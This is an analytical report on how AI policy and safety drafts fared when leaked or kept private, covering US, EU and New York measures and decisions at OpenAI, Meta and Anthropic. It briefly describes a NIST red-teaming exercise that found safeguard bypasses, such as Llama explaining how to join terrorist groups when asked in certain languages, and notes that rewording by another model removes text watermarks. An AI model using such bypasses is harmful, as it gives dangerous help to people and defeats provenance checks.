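In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal on the AI part, subject to formal approval. The deal kept the plan's central measure, the delay, despite the leak and six months of public argument, and fixed the new dates at December 2027 and August 2028. It also added a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. The data-protection changes are in a separate bill.

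### The self-regulatory body that stalled

Some officials in Washington wanted the AI industry to regulate itself under government supervision. Their model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers under the authority of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) described in July a plan for a new body that would vet the safety of models and report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Its sources declined to be named because the plan was not public. Treasury Secretary Bessent had helped develop the plan and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it, but Trump had not yet seen it. How the body would test models and who would pay were still undecided.

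Whether this proposal counts as cautious depends on what it is compared with. A standing body to vet models would have been stricter than the voluntary testing in Executive Order 14409. But after the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June and pressed OpenAI to change another model before release, companies complained that such interventions were unpredictable. Part of the plan's appeal was that it would give companies more certainty and more say over the standards.

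The plan had unusually good prospects for a proposal to supervise AI companies. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a similar scheme the same week, and the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX all praised it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that industry and government could soon agree. Sacks was less keen, and in reaction to a strong new Chinese model he said America was "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of AI models.

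Officials turned the idea into a draft executive order and circulated it within the administration. Two people who had seen a draft described it to The Information for *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On August 28, Lily Hess (2026) wrote in *US still pinning down AI approach* that progress had reportedly stalled and that the White House was also considering a ban on Chinese open models.

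The July report came before the order stalled, so publicity could have contributed. That suspicion is weak, because the companies with the most to lose from a strict regulator had welcomed a public version of nearly the same idea. An objection inside the administration seems at least as likely a cause. Sacks had voiced one, but he was talking about government approval in general, and his remark doesn't establish that he blocked this order.

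The approach that followed the stalled plan relied more on the companies' goodwill. Robles reported that when the White House unveiled its accord with AI companies in September, the vice president praised working with them instead of regulating them. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre, a supposedly independent division, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The stalled plan would have put vetting in a separate body under a financial regulator, farther from the president's staff.

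### The red-teaming report that nobody published

In October 2024 NIST, the US standards agency, helped run a red-teaming exercise, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The exercise was part of ARIA, a programme NIST launched that spring to learn how AI systems affect people in real use (NIST, *AI Evaluations*, 2024).

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes how the exercise worked. The organisers began with an online round open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. They chose the red team from the 30 highest scorers and brought it to a security conference in Virginia. Four owners of AI systems had volunteered products for testing. Two teams tried to make the products fail in six categories of risk, and they also judged whether NIST's own guide to those risks was a useful basis for testing.

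Testers found 139 new ways around AI safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which draws on Wired's August 2025 investigation. Meta's Llama model, for instance, would explain how to join terrorist groups if asked in Russian, Gujarati or certain other languages. The testers also found some of the risk categories in the government's guide too vague to use. They wrote a report, but NIST never published it.

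According to several of Wired's sources, officials held the report back because they did not want to clash with the incoming Trump administration. This is the best-supported explanation, although it rests on anonymous sources. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. One participant hinted at the same reason in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), noting that the date was January 2025 and inviting readers to "draw your own conclusions". A former NIST employee said it had been very difficult to publish such work even under President Biden, and an anonymous participant suspected that the reason was hostility to anything connected with diversity policies.

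If the main account is right, this is a clear case of officials withholding a report because they expected a backlash, and they may have guessed wrong. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI action plan called for red teaming of the kind the report described. But the plan also ordered NIST to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its risk guidance, which the testers had used as their framework. Because nobody published the report, the new officials' reaction is unknown. They might have welcomed the exploits the testers found but attacked the categories they used.

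There was a reasonable argument for withholding part of the report, since working exploits can help attackers, but NIST could have removed those details and still published the criticism of its own guide. Company representatives attended the exercise, so the owners of the tested products could learn about the weaknesses, but other businesses that had built on Llama could not. In October 2025, two months after Wired had named NIST, Kennedy and colleagues still referred to "an undisclosed U.S. government partner" at the conference.

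### A public bill with a private rewrite

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores wrote New York's RAISE Act to make frontier AI developers prepare safety plans and report incidents. After the legislature passed it publicly in 2025, the bill entered a private stage in which Governor Kathy Hochul could sign it, veto it or negotiate changes.

In December she sent back a marked-up version. People who had reviewed it told Axios that she had replaced the original text with language almost identical to California's SB 53. The original would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 has no such ban, so copying it would have removed the bill's strictest provision.

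The final law departs from California's by requiring developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours rather than 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The 72-hour deadline was in the original bill. Hochul may have kept it in her rewrite, or the sponsors may have recovered it in the talks that followed. Either way, the sponsors were negotiating from a public text that the legislature had already passed, which put them in a much stronger position than an official whose superiors quietly drop a memo.

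### The EU code drafted in public

The EU went further with its code of practice for general-purpose AI and deliberately published the drafts. The voluntary code explains how companies that make models such as those behind ChatGPT can meet their duties under the AI Act. Independent experts wrote it for the Commission, with comments from nearly a thousand participants. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, before the final version in July 2025.

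One provision lists the "systemic risks" that makers of the most capable models must always assess. Its treatment of discrimination changed as the drafting went on:

- The first draft named large-scale discrimination among six types of risk, along with cyberattacks and loss of control.
- The second draft kept it but narrowed it to illegal discrimination.
- The third draft moved it to a further list of risks for companies to consider.
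- The final code has four compulsory risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but a company may conclude that its model poses none.

The drafts were public, and civil society groups protested after reading the third one, four months before the final text, but discrimination stayed off the compulsory list.

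The drafters had a legal reason for the change. The AI Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler software can discriminate when it sorts job applications. Political pressure for lighter regulation was also growing in early 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that leading AI companies had their own workshops with the drafters. The drafters published no fourth draft, so they made the last round of changes out of public view.

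Openness did provide a record, so anyone can see in which draft discrimination lost its place and ask the drafters why. For the red-teaming report, even the name of the person who decided not to publish it is missing from the public record.

### Whether leaks hurt caution more

Both drafts that would have loosened the rules were cut back somewhat after they leaked, but kept their main purpose. Executive Order 14409, a more cautious measure, followed much the same course. This fits the idea that exposure weakens any ambitious draft, whether it loosens or tightens the rules, by giving organised opponents time to attack its least popular clause. It counts against the stronger claim that leaks are especially harmful to cautious drafts.

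The survival of two leaked drafts that would loosen safety rules is weak evidence about the effect of leaks, because two cases are very few. If each draft had only an even chance of surviving, both would still survive a quarter of the time. Drafts also change when nobody leaks them, and neither text has a comparable unleaked draft to show how much.

The two drafts also differed in presidential support. Trump had publicly backed a ban on state AI rules before the order against them leaked, but he had not seen the plan for a self-regulatory body when the press described it. His support could explain why the first order recovered from its pause and the second stalled, even if secrecy and publicity had no effect. Separating these influences would require cautious drafts that a president was committed to and drafts loosening rules that lacked such support.

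The cases also come from different kinds of institution. The White House can issue an order quickly, while the Commission needs the agreement of the European Parliament and 27 governments, and a standards agency can withhold a report by taking no action. A comparison within one institution would be fairer. The Commission revises many proposals each year and keeps the successive versions, so researchers with access to its files could compare leaked proposals with similar ones that did not leak, and check whether the leaked ones lost their cautious clauses more often.

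## Safety proposals dropped inside companies before outsiders knew

OpenAI and Meta have both rejected safety proposals that outsiders didn't know about. Leaks can't have caused these rejections, because outsiders learned of the proposals only afterwards, from employees who talked to reporters or from internal documents disclosed in a lawsuit. The cases show what executives object to when the public doesn't know about a proposal. They are probably not typical, since proposals that nobody minded losing would not have been reported.

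### OpenAI's text watermark

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or piece of a word, from several plausible ones. A text watermark nudges those choices into a pattern that readers don't notice but a detector can find. The detector needs a fair amount of text, so it works better on an essay than on a sentence.

In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal revealed that OpenAI had built a watermarking tool to detect text written by ChatGPT. Staff had argued about the tool for two years, and it had been ready for about a year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector* (2024). Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Leadership Split Over In-House AI Watermarking Technology* reported that internal documents rated it 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text.

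That figure is hard to interpret without knowing which errors it includes. It could mean that the detector catches 999 of every 1,000 watermarked essays, or that it clears 999 of every 1,000 essays students wrote themselves. If the detector wrongly flagged one in 1,000 essays students wrote themselves, a university that checked 100,000 such essays would accuse about 100 innocent students.

In an April 2023 survey, people worldwide favoured a detection tool by four to one. But in another survey that month, described in a Journal passage quoted in *4th August 2024* (Willison, 2024), 69% of ChatGPT users expected false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. These users might accept a rule requiring every company to use watermarks, but OpenAI was deciding whether to go first.

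OpenAI confirmed that the watermarking method existed and said it was still considering it while researching alternatives, TechSpot reported. Its public explanation was mostly technical. The watermark survived simple paraphrasing, but a user could defeat it by having another AI model reword the text, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans*. OpenAI also worried about stigmatising people who use AI to write in a second language. Some staff still thought the watermark worked, while others suggested methods that the Journal called "potentially less controversial among users but unproven", a phrase The Verge Today repeated.

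In 2023, OpenAI joined a White House pledge to develop ways of telling users when content is AI-generated, "such as a watermarking system". The Columbia Journalism Review contrasted that pledge with OpenAI's unreleased text watermarking tool. However, the detailed commitments covered only audio and visual content, so OpenAI could withhold the tool without breaking them.

After the proposal became public, teachers and others who wanted the tool knew about it, but OpenAI kept considering it without releasing it. Google, by contrast, released the code for its own text watermark, SynthID Text, in October 2024 and reported a live test on about 20 million answers from its Gemini chatbot. Users rated watermarked and ordinary answers about equally, but they didn't know which answers were watermarked, so the test could not measure the reluctance that OpenAI's survey had found.

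By 2026 European law had started to address the disadvantage of being the first company to watermark its text. The AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated text in a form that software can recognise, though the digital omnibus would give existing systems longer to comply. Users have less reason to leave ChatGPT over a watermark if its rivals must have one too. People can still get around the law's requirement by rewording the text or running an open model with the watermark switched off.

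### The account OpenAI did not report

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's systems flagged the account, and about a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. The company banned the account but did not report it. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five children at her former school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself.

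The Journal reported the staff debate later that month. OpenAI said it had considered a referral, but the chats had not met its threshold, which required evidence of an imminent and credible threat. According to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, some staff had wanted the company to refer more than its usual 15 to 30 cases a year to the authorities, while its lawyers argued for users' privacy. The push for more referrals is closer to a draft safety measure than the decision about one user is, because it would have changed the company's practice, but the reports describe a discussion rather than a written proposal.

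Lawsuits filed in 2026 give a different explanation. In *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, Bond (2026) reported claims that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, blocked recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this. British Columbia sued on September 21, alleging that Sam Altman and other leaders overruled the safety team. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the province bases that claim on what whistleblowers told the Journal, so the complaint does not independently confirm the newspaper's account.

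If the company's critics are right, it decided against the referral because it expected a backlash. That expectation would have been realistic. Later in the summer of 2025, OpenAI disclosed that it might report threatening conversations to the police, and Al-Sibai recorded many users' outrage in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. This was too late to have influenced the June decision. After the shooting, people were angry that the company had stayed silent. An executive who sets policy by guessing what will upset the public can therefore be right for a few months and then disastrously wrong.

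OpenAI was slow to volunteer what it knew. Provincial officials say its representatives did not mention the flagged account at a meeting on February 11, the day after the attack, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Flagged Tumbler Ridge Suspect in 2025*. The company asked for a police contact the next day. Later that month, after federal ministers had called another meeting "disappointing", OpenAI executive O'Leary wrote to the Canadian government about changes to the company's procedures. OpenAI had loosened its criteria for considering a referral, so a user no longer had to reveal a target, method and time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the same account if it found it today, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*. The article also reports that the shooter had used a second account after OpenAI banned the first.

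Altman apologised to the town in April, and British Columbia is asking the court to order further changes. The staff who wanted more referrals got much of what they had asked for. It is impossible to tell how much of the change came from the Journal's story, since the killings alone might have forced OpenAI to act.

### Meta's rules for chatbots and children

In August 2025 Reuters obtained "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a Meta document of more than 200 pages setting out for staff and contractors what the company's chatbots could say. One overly permissive rule allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document, according to the Reuters report carried by Global News.

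Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. It called their inclusion an error. The *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots* from Senator Markey's office pointed out that the company had used the guidelines internally and had not revised them until they were about to become public. The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025) reported that Meta later restricted its chatbots from discussing romance or self-harm with teenagers. Exposure clearly helped make Meta more cautious here. The speed of the first correction suggests that technical difficulty had not been what delayed it.

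The leaked text could not show whether anyone at Meta had asked for stricter rules. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), Senator Josh Hawley demanded "every draft, redline, and final version" by September 19. Comparing the versions could reveal who had proposed a ban and who had removed it. Meta could not withhold the drafts under the deliberative process privilege, which covers only government bodies.

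In January 2026 Reuters reported on internal Meta messages that New Mexico had filed in its child-safety lawsuit against the company. Meta's child-safety staff had objected in early 2024 to romantic chatbots for users under 18. That March an employee wrote that colleagues had "pushed hard for parental controls" to turn the chatbots off, but that the AI group's leaders had refused, citing a decision by Mark Zuckerberg. According to a summary of a February meeting, Zuckerberg wanted the company to be less restrictive than staff proposed and to emphasize choice and "non-censorship".

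Meta accused the state of cherry-picking documents. It had earlier refused to add parental controls, but in October 2025, about a year and a half after the employee's message, it announced controls that would let parents turn off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to the characters while it built a new version.

Willison (2025), in *15th August 2025*, found Meta's decision to keep the standards confidential understandable but regrettable, because such documents are some of the best evidence of how a chatbot should behave. A company could publish its rules and still keep its internal arguments over them private. Had Meta done so, outside child-safety groups could have objected to the passage about children.

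The Journal had reported in 2020, when Meta was still called Facebook, that executives had shelved or weakened several internal efforts to make the site less polarising. One project would have reduced the reach of posts spread by unusually active users. Since the far right had more such users than the far left, policy staff expected it to affect conservative content more. They also worried that it would affect harmless enthusiasts, such as a Girl Scout troop. Zuckerberg approved the project but cut its strength by 80%. Facebook replied that it had made other changes to reduce polarisation.

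### Which objections secrecy could have answered

The objections in these cases were of several kinds, and a company's fear of hostile publicity was only one of them.

| Proposal | Public or political backlash | Commercial cost | Law and privacy | Doubts about need or effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark ChatGPT's text | Users expected false accusations | Nearly 30% of users might use it less | None reported | Another model could remove the mark |
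| Report the account to police | Alleged in lawsuits; OpenAI denies it | None reported | Lawyers argued for privacy | Chats fell below the threshold |
| Give parents control of Meta's chatbots | Possibly, if "non-censorship" was a political concern | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Limit Facebook's most active users | Staff expected a larger effect on conservatives | None reported | None reported | Might affect harmless users |

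People may have had reasons that the records don't show. For example, Meta may well have expected romantic chatbots to keep teenagers using its products, but the messages described here do not establish that. People also tend to give respectable reasons for their decisions. An executive worried about headlines may prefer to talk about privacy, and someone who opposed a proposal out of real concern for privacy may later struggle to convince a court of that.

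Keeping the drafts confidential could not have removed most of these objections. OpenAI's customers would have learned about the watermark when it launched, and parental controls are useless unless parents know about them. Confidentiality protects a proposal from criticism while people are still working on it, but it doesn't help much when executives fear the reaction to the finished measure.

### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

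A company may also avoid a firm safety promise because it fears criticism if it has to back out later. The best evidence on this comes from version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the February 2026 rewrite that dropped the company's pledge to pause.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explained his reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He had started pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before the public heard about it. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, said many staff could follow early discussions from January 2025 and see near-final drafts for at least three months before release. Karnofsky also collected private feedback on previews.

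This draft proposed loosening a safety rule, and confidentiality kept it from many of the people most likely to oppose it. Some outsiders had considered the pause commitment when deciding whether to work at Anthropic or how far to trust it, but they could not argue for keeping the commitment because they didn't know the company was preparing to drop it. Secrecy can protect whichever proposal insiders favour, including a less cautious one.

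Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 gave three main reasons for the change:

- Tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold.
- Governments had moved slowly on AI safety, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company could not meet the strictest requirements alone.

Karnofsky added that the old pledge had discouraged people at Anthropic from declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He did not think they had made any unreasonable decisions, but he had felt "an enormous amount of pressure". This resembles the chilling effect of publicity, except that people feared the consequences of the company's own rule.

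GovAI found an escape clause in the earlier versions of the pledge. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being close to causing a global catastrophe. The second let it lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent safeguards was about to cross a threshold. Yet employees had often described the policy as binding. In the LessWrong comments on Karnofsky's post, Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, said that staff had told him this more than a dozen times. Thomas agreed that the company and many employees, himself included, had made the commitments sound too firm.

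### Whether fear of retreat deters promises

Karnofsky complained that people treated the first policy as a "sacred cow" and saw any loosening as dishonourable. He wrote that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" policy at the start if he had expected this. He thought it unhealthy for companies to fear admitting mistakes, and wanted people to judge each revision on its merits.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that this anger was how the promise was supposed to work. No court could enforce the policy, so the company's main reason to keep it was that people would be furious if it didn't. Habryka, whose position was between the two, thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still face consequences for breaking a promise.

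A small calculation with invented numbers helps to separate these claims. Suppose a safety promise brings a company a benefit of 10 in trust and recruitment. There is a 30% chance that the promise later becomes costly to keep. If that happens, the company will either keep it or break it and face criticism, whichever costs less. The company's expected gain is:

expected gain = 10 − 0.3 × (the smaller of the cost of keeping the promise and the cost of criticism)

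| Cost of keeping it | Cost of criticism | Expected gain | Does the company promise? | If the promise becomes costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 4 | Yes | Breaks it |
| 30 | 40 | 1 | Yes | Keeps it |
| 50 | 20 | 4 | Yes | Breaks it |
| 50 | 40 | −2 | No | No promise to keep |

In this model, harsher criticism makes the company keep the promise if doing so would cost 30, but stops the company from making it if keeping it would cost 50. Karnofsky and Mowshowitz can therefore both be right. In the model, harsher criticism deters only promises that the company would otherwise have broken once they became costly.

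Losing such a promise can still be harmful. In the example, there was a 70% chance that the promise would never have become burdensome and the company would have kept it. A promise can also do some good before the company breaks it. Karnofsky believes the old policy made Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, because everyone in the company knew leadership had publicly committed to that goal. The model also assumes that critics punish only harmful retreats. If they punish sensible corrections just as harshly, companies have a reason to promise less and leave bad rules in place.

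Karnofsky's account is weak evidence of how often this happens. He was defending an unpopular decision and describing what he would have done in different circumstances. He also thought a commitment to pause unilaterally was a bad idea on its merits, so he might have opposed it even if nobody would have complained about a retreat. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, likewise said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Competition is a better explanation than fear of criticism for Anthropic's withdrawal of the pledge, since the company expected the withdrawal to upset people.

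Version 3.0 requires outside review of Anthropic's risk reports only once models reach a very high level of capability. Karnofsky said the threshold should ideally have been somewhat lower. It was set so high partly because the company might commit to outside review and then find no suitable reviewer, and partly because the drafters had limited time to refine it. Anthropic planned to run such reviews earlier but did not commit to doing so.

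GovAI's researchers were unhappy at first that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, but they came to accept much of the company's case. They compared dropping the pledge with keeping it and either pausing or using its escape clause. Using the clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own models added little risk. The researchers preferred an open change to a promise the company wouldn't keep, but worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

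### Caution without a binding promise

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10, 2026, that it had met its threshold for AI speeding up AI research. The company based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen from current ones. Under its earlier, stricter policy, a similar finding could have required it to pause or slow down. The announcement fits Karnofsky's prediction that the company would find it easier to be honest about risk once honesty no longer triggered a pause. But it appeared in a filing for a share sale, where hiding a known risk can lead to lawsuits, so the policy change may not be the reason for the disclosure.

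On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company had postponed the model's training, while Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrote that it had delayed the release and limited staff use of the model. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, so anyone who had opposed the delay for fear that the share price would fall would have been wrong. However, one morning's trading can't show how investors would react to a longer pause.

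Anthropic also said it would try a 14-day wait before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. The wait in the imagined researcher's memo is the same length but applies to a different stage. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls the company's voluntary measures "first steps" that he hopes to formalise over time.

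Outsiders currently can't hold Anthropic to a pause. In April, according to its log of policy changes, the company clarified that it could pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost to itself. A six-week delay with a rising share price probably doesn't meet that test, but Amodei said the delay could last longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

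## Company drafts that became public early

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had written and had been showing to congressional offices. The usual worry about selective disclosure is the reverse, that officials will show a draft to the company it would bind. After the leak, many of Anthropic's angriest critics wanted stricter rules.

### Anthropic's draft bill

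The draft grew out of the Advanced AI Framework, in which Anthropic had publicly proposed rules for companies like itself in June. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that the framework would let governments block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" and impose fines tied to a company's global revenue. It would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, from companies that earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. Anthropic also wanted state AI rules to stay in force unless Congress passed a law at least as rigorous as Anthropic's proposal, according to Quartz (2026).

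Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said after the leak that federal policymakers had wanted to see how the framework would look as a bill. The company drafted its ideas as legislation and gave the text to a few offices already working on the subject. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reprinted Cimino's statement and complained that the company was still offering such a text in September.

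Anthropic's draft bill let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The harm had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, and it had to involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured (Reuters, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, 2026).

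Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, under the draft, the Commerce Department had to petition a federal court to block a model, and no other agency or official could suspend one. Independent evaluators would check the companies' models and report any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. A company could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

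| Subject | Public framework, June | Leaked draft, October | Cimino's response to critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that justifies blocking a model | "Significant risk of catastrophic harm" | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries | Probably time to reconsider the thresholds |
| How the government blocks it | Governments have the power to block | Commerce must persuade a federal court | Keep the court, but don't set the bar so high that nobody uses the power |
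| State laws | Stay unless federal law is at least as rigorous | Federal law overrides state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports | Rewrite to leave states a larger role |

The draft bill was weaker than the framework would have led readers to expect. Part of the difference is that a bill has to define "catastrophic" and specify who decides, while a framework can leave both open. But the framework had set a condition regarding state laws, and critics' main complaint was that the draft didn't meet it.

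### Why safety advocates objected

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared the company's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July after a discussion draft in June. Both bills required outside evaluators, but Anthropic's set no standards or licences for them and let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point."

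Anthropic's draft also made blocking a model harder. The court would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model. The court would hear about that harm anyway, because the department would have to prove it, but the wording favoured the developer.

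Both bills would override state laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but not child-safety laws. Anthropic's would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It would not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could fix the thresholds if they turned out to be wrong.

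Hashim did praise the draft's provisions on company security. The draft also dealt with models escaping containment and with AI automating AI research, which he considered improvements on the FRONTIER Act. Whether the proposal was cautious depends on what it is compared with. It would have added to federal law, which required no outside evaluation, but it would also have removed state powers that were already in force or about to be.

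Mowshowitz objected to the circulation as well as the text. Legislators treat a company's draft as what the company is asking for, and Anthropic had a reputation for wanting tough rules. An office that received this text could reasonably conclude that even the safety-minded side would accept it. Safety advocates couldn't correct that impression while the draft was private, because they didn't know it existed.

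### The company's defence

Cimino replied that the text did not include everything Anthropic wanted to see in law. Some ideas, such as those in Dario Amodei's recent essay on slowing the pace of AI development, were too new for the company to know whether they could become legislation. The damage thresholds came directly from California law. He also said that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass anything that did not limit regulation somewhere, so a bill that did not override state laws might fail.

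Cimino compared the blocking power with the way courts handle urgent dangers in workplaces and chemical plants. Mowshowitz answered that a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop the model first and argue afterwards. He noted that under the workplace rules, officials can get a temporary court order without notifying the other side. Cimino also said the draft left export controls and other national security powers in place. The government had used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models offline in June without a hearing, which gave the company both a respectable reason and an obvious commercial reason to want a judge involved.

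Within three days of publication, Cimino called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. The new version would make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate whether a company can shut a model down. He was vaguer about the other complaints. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described the company as on the defensive.

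The leak most likely caused the promise, because the promise followed it so quickly. Congressional offices may have raised the same objections privately in September, but the company's response does not mention this, and Cimino organised his statement around the public criticism. The leak also made the draft less useful as a starting point, because any office that borrowed its language would now have to defend it to people who had read it. The leak did not kill the bill, since no member had introduced it.

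A leak can thus make a draft more cautious when the people excluded from the private discussion want more caution than those in it. In May, opponents of the order on testing frontier models reached the president by phone and won a shorter testing window, whereas in October the people who had not seen the draft wanted it stronger.

### Amodei's account in December

Amodei gave his own explanation on December 7, after Bullock wrote that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things about safety legislation but that people should now judge the company by its actions. According to 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, Amodei said the October text was an attempt to put the framework into legislative language because some congressional offices had asked for it. He said it was not a full legislative package or even a first draft.

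Anthropic's CEO admitted two mistakes and took responsibility for both. The team had packaged the language so that it looked complete, which made it easy to misread as a finished bill once it leaked. The team had also written the override of state laws too broadly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) adds that he thought the team had gone beyond its task, and that he said Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed.

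Amodei also said he had never read the text, because it was not a major effort to pass a real bill. For a real bill, he said, he would have read every word twice, spent weeks in Washington talking to members of Congress and probably published the text. He contrasted the draft with his work in 2024 on SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed. Amodei had judged that SB 1047 would almost certainly fail unless at least one large AI company was neutral, so he sketched several alternative structures for it, discussed them with its sponsors and wrote most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments.

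This account is plausible and fits Cimino's on the main points. But Cimino had called the text a "draft" in October, and Amodei was writing after seven weeks of criticism, when he had good reason to make it sound minor. The offices that received it had no way of knowing that the chief executive hadn't read it, so to them it was a bill from Anthropic.

By then Amodei had taken a clearer public line on state laws, writing in his November 30 essay that a federal bill should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. This position is much closer to the critics' view than the leaked text was. It is also close to what the company had said in June, so the leak may have only pulled Anthropic back to its earlier position. The midterm elections had also changed what Congress was likely to pass, which gave the company another reason to ask for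 more.

### Aschenbrenner's planning document

Anthropic's staff had permission to show their draft to outsiders. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI researcher who worked on controlling future AI systems, lost his job in April 2024 after showing a document to three outside researchers.

He told his side to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June. The document, on which he wanted comments, was a set of rough ideas about the preparation, safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. He said he had first checked it for sensitive material and removed a reference to a future computing cluster, and that sharing safety ideas with outside researchers was normal at OpenAI at the time.

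Aschenbrenner said that when he asked what had been confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness. He thought this was no secret. OpenAI had announced in July 2023 that it aimed to solve the problem of controlling AI much smarter than humans within four years, which implied a similar date.

OpenAI regarded the sharing as a leak. Aschenbrenner had earlier written a memo calling the company's security inadequate against foreign spies, and received a formal warning for later sending it to members of the board. He said the company told him that the warning was a large part of why it fired him instead of warning him again. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times in July 2024 that his concerns did not lead to his departure, and that the company disagreed with many of his claims about its work.

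The two accounts are partly compatible. Aschenbrenner accepts that he shared the document, and a company may treat its planning dates as confidential even if an outsider could guess them. A rival might learn something from a date in an internal plan that it could not learn from a public announcement. The dispute is over whether the breach was the real reason for his dismissal or a pretext, and the document that could help settle it has never been made public. Aschenbrenner is also the main source for what the company told him in private.

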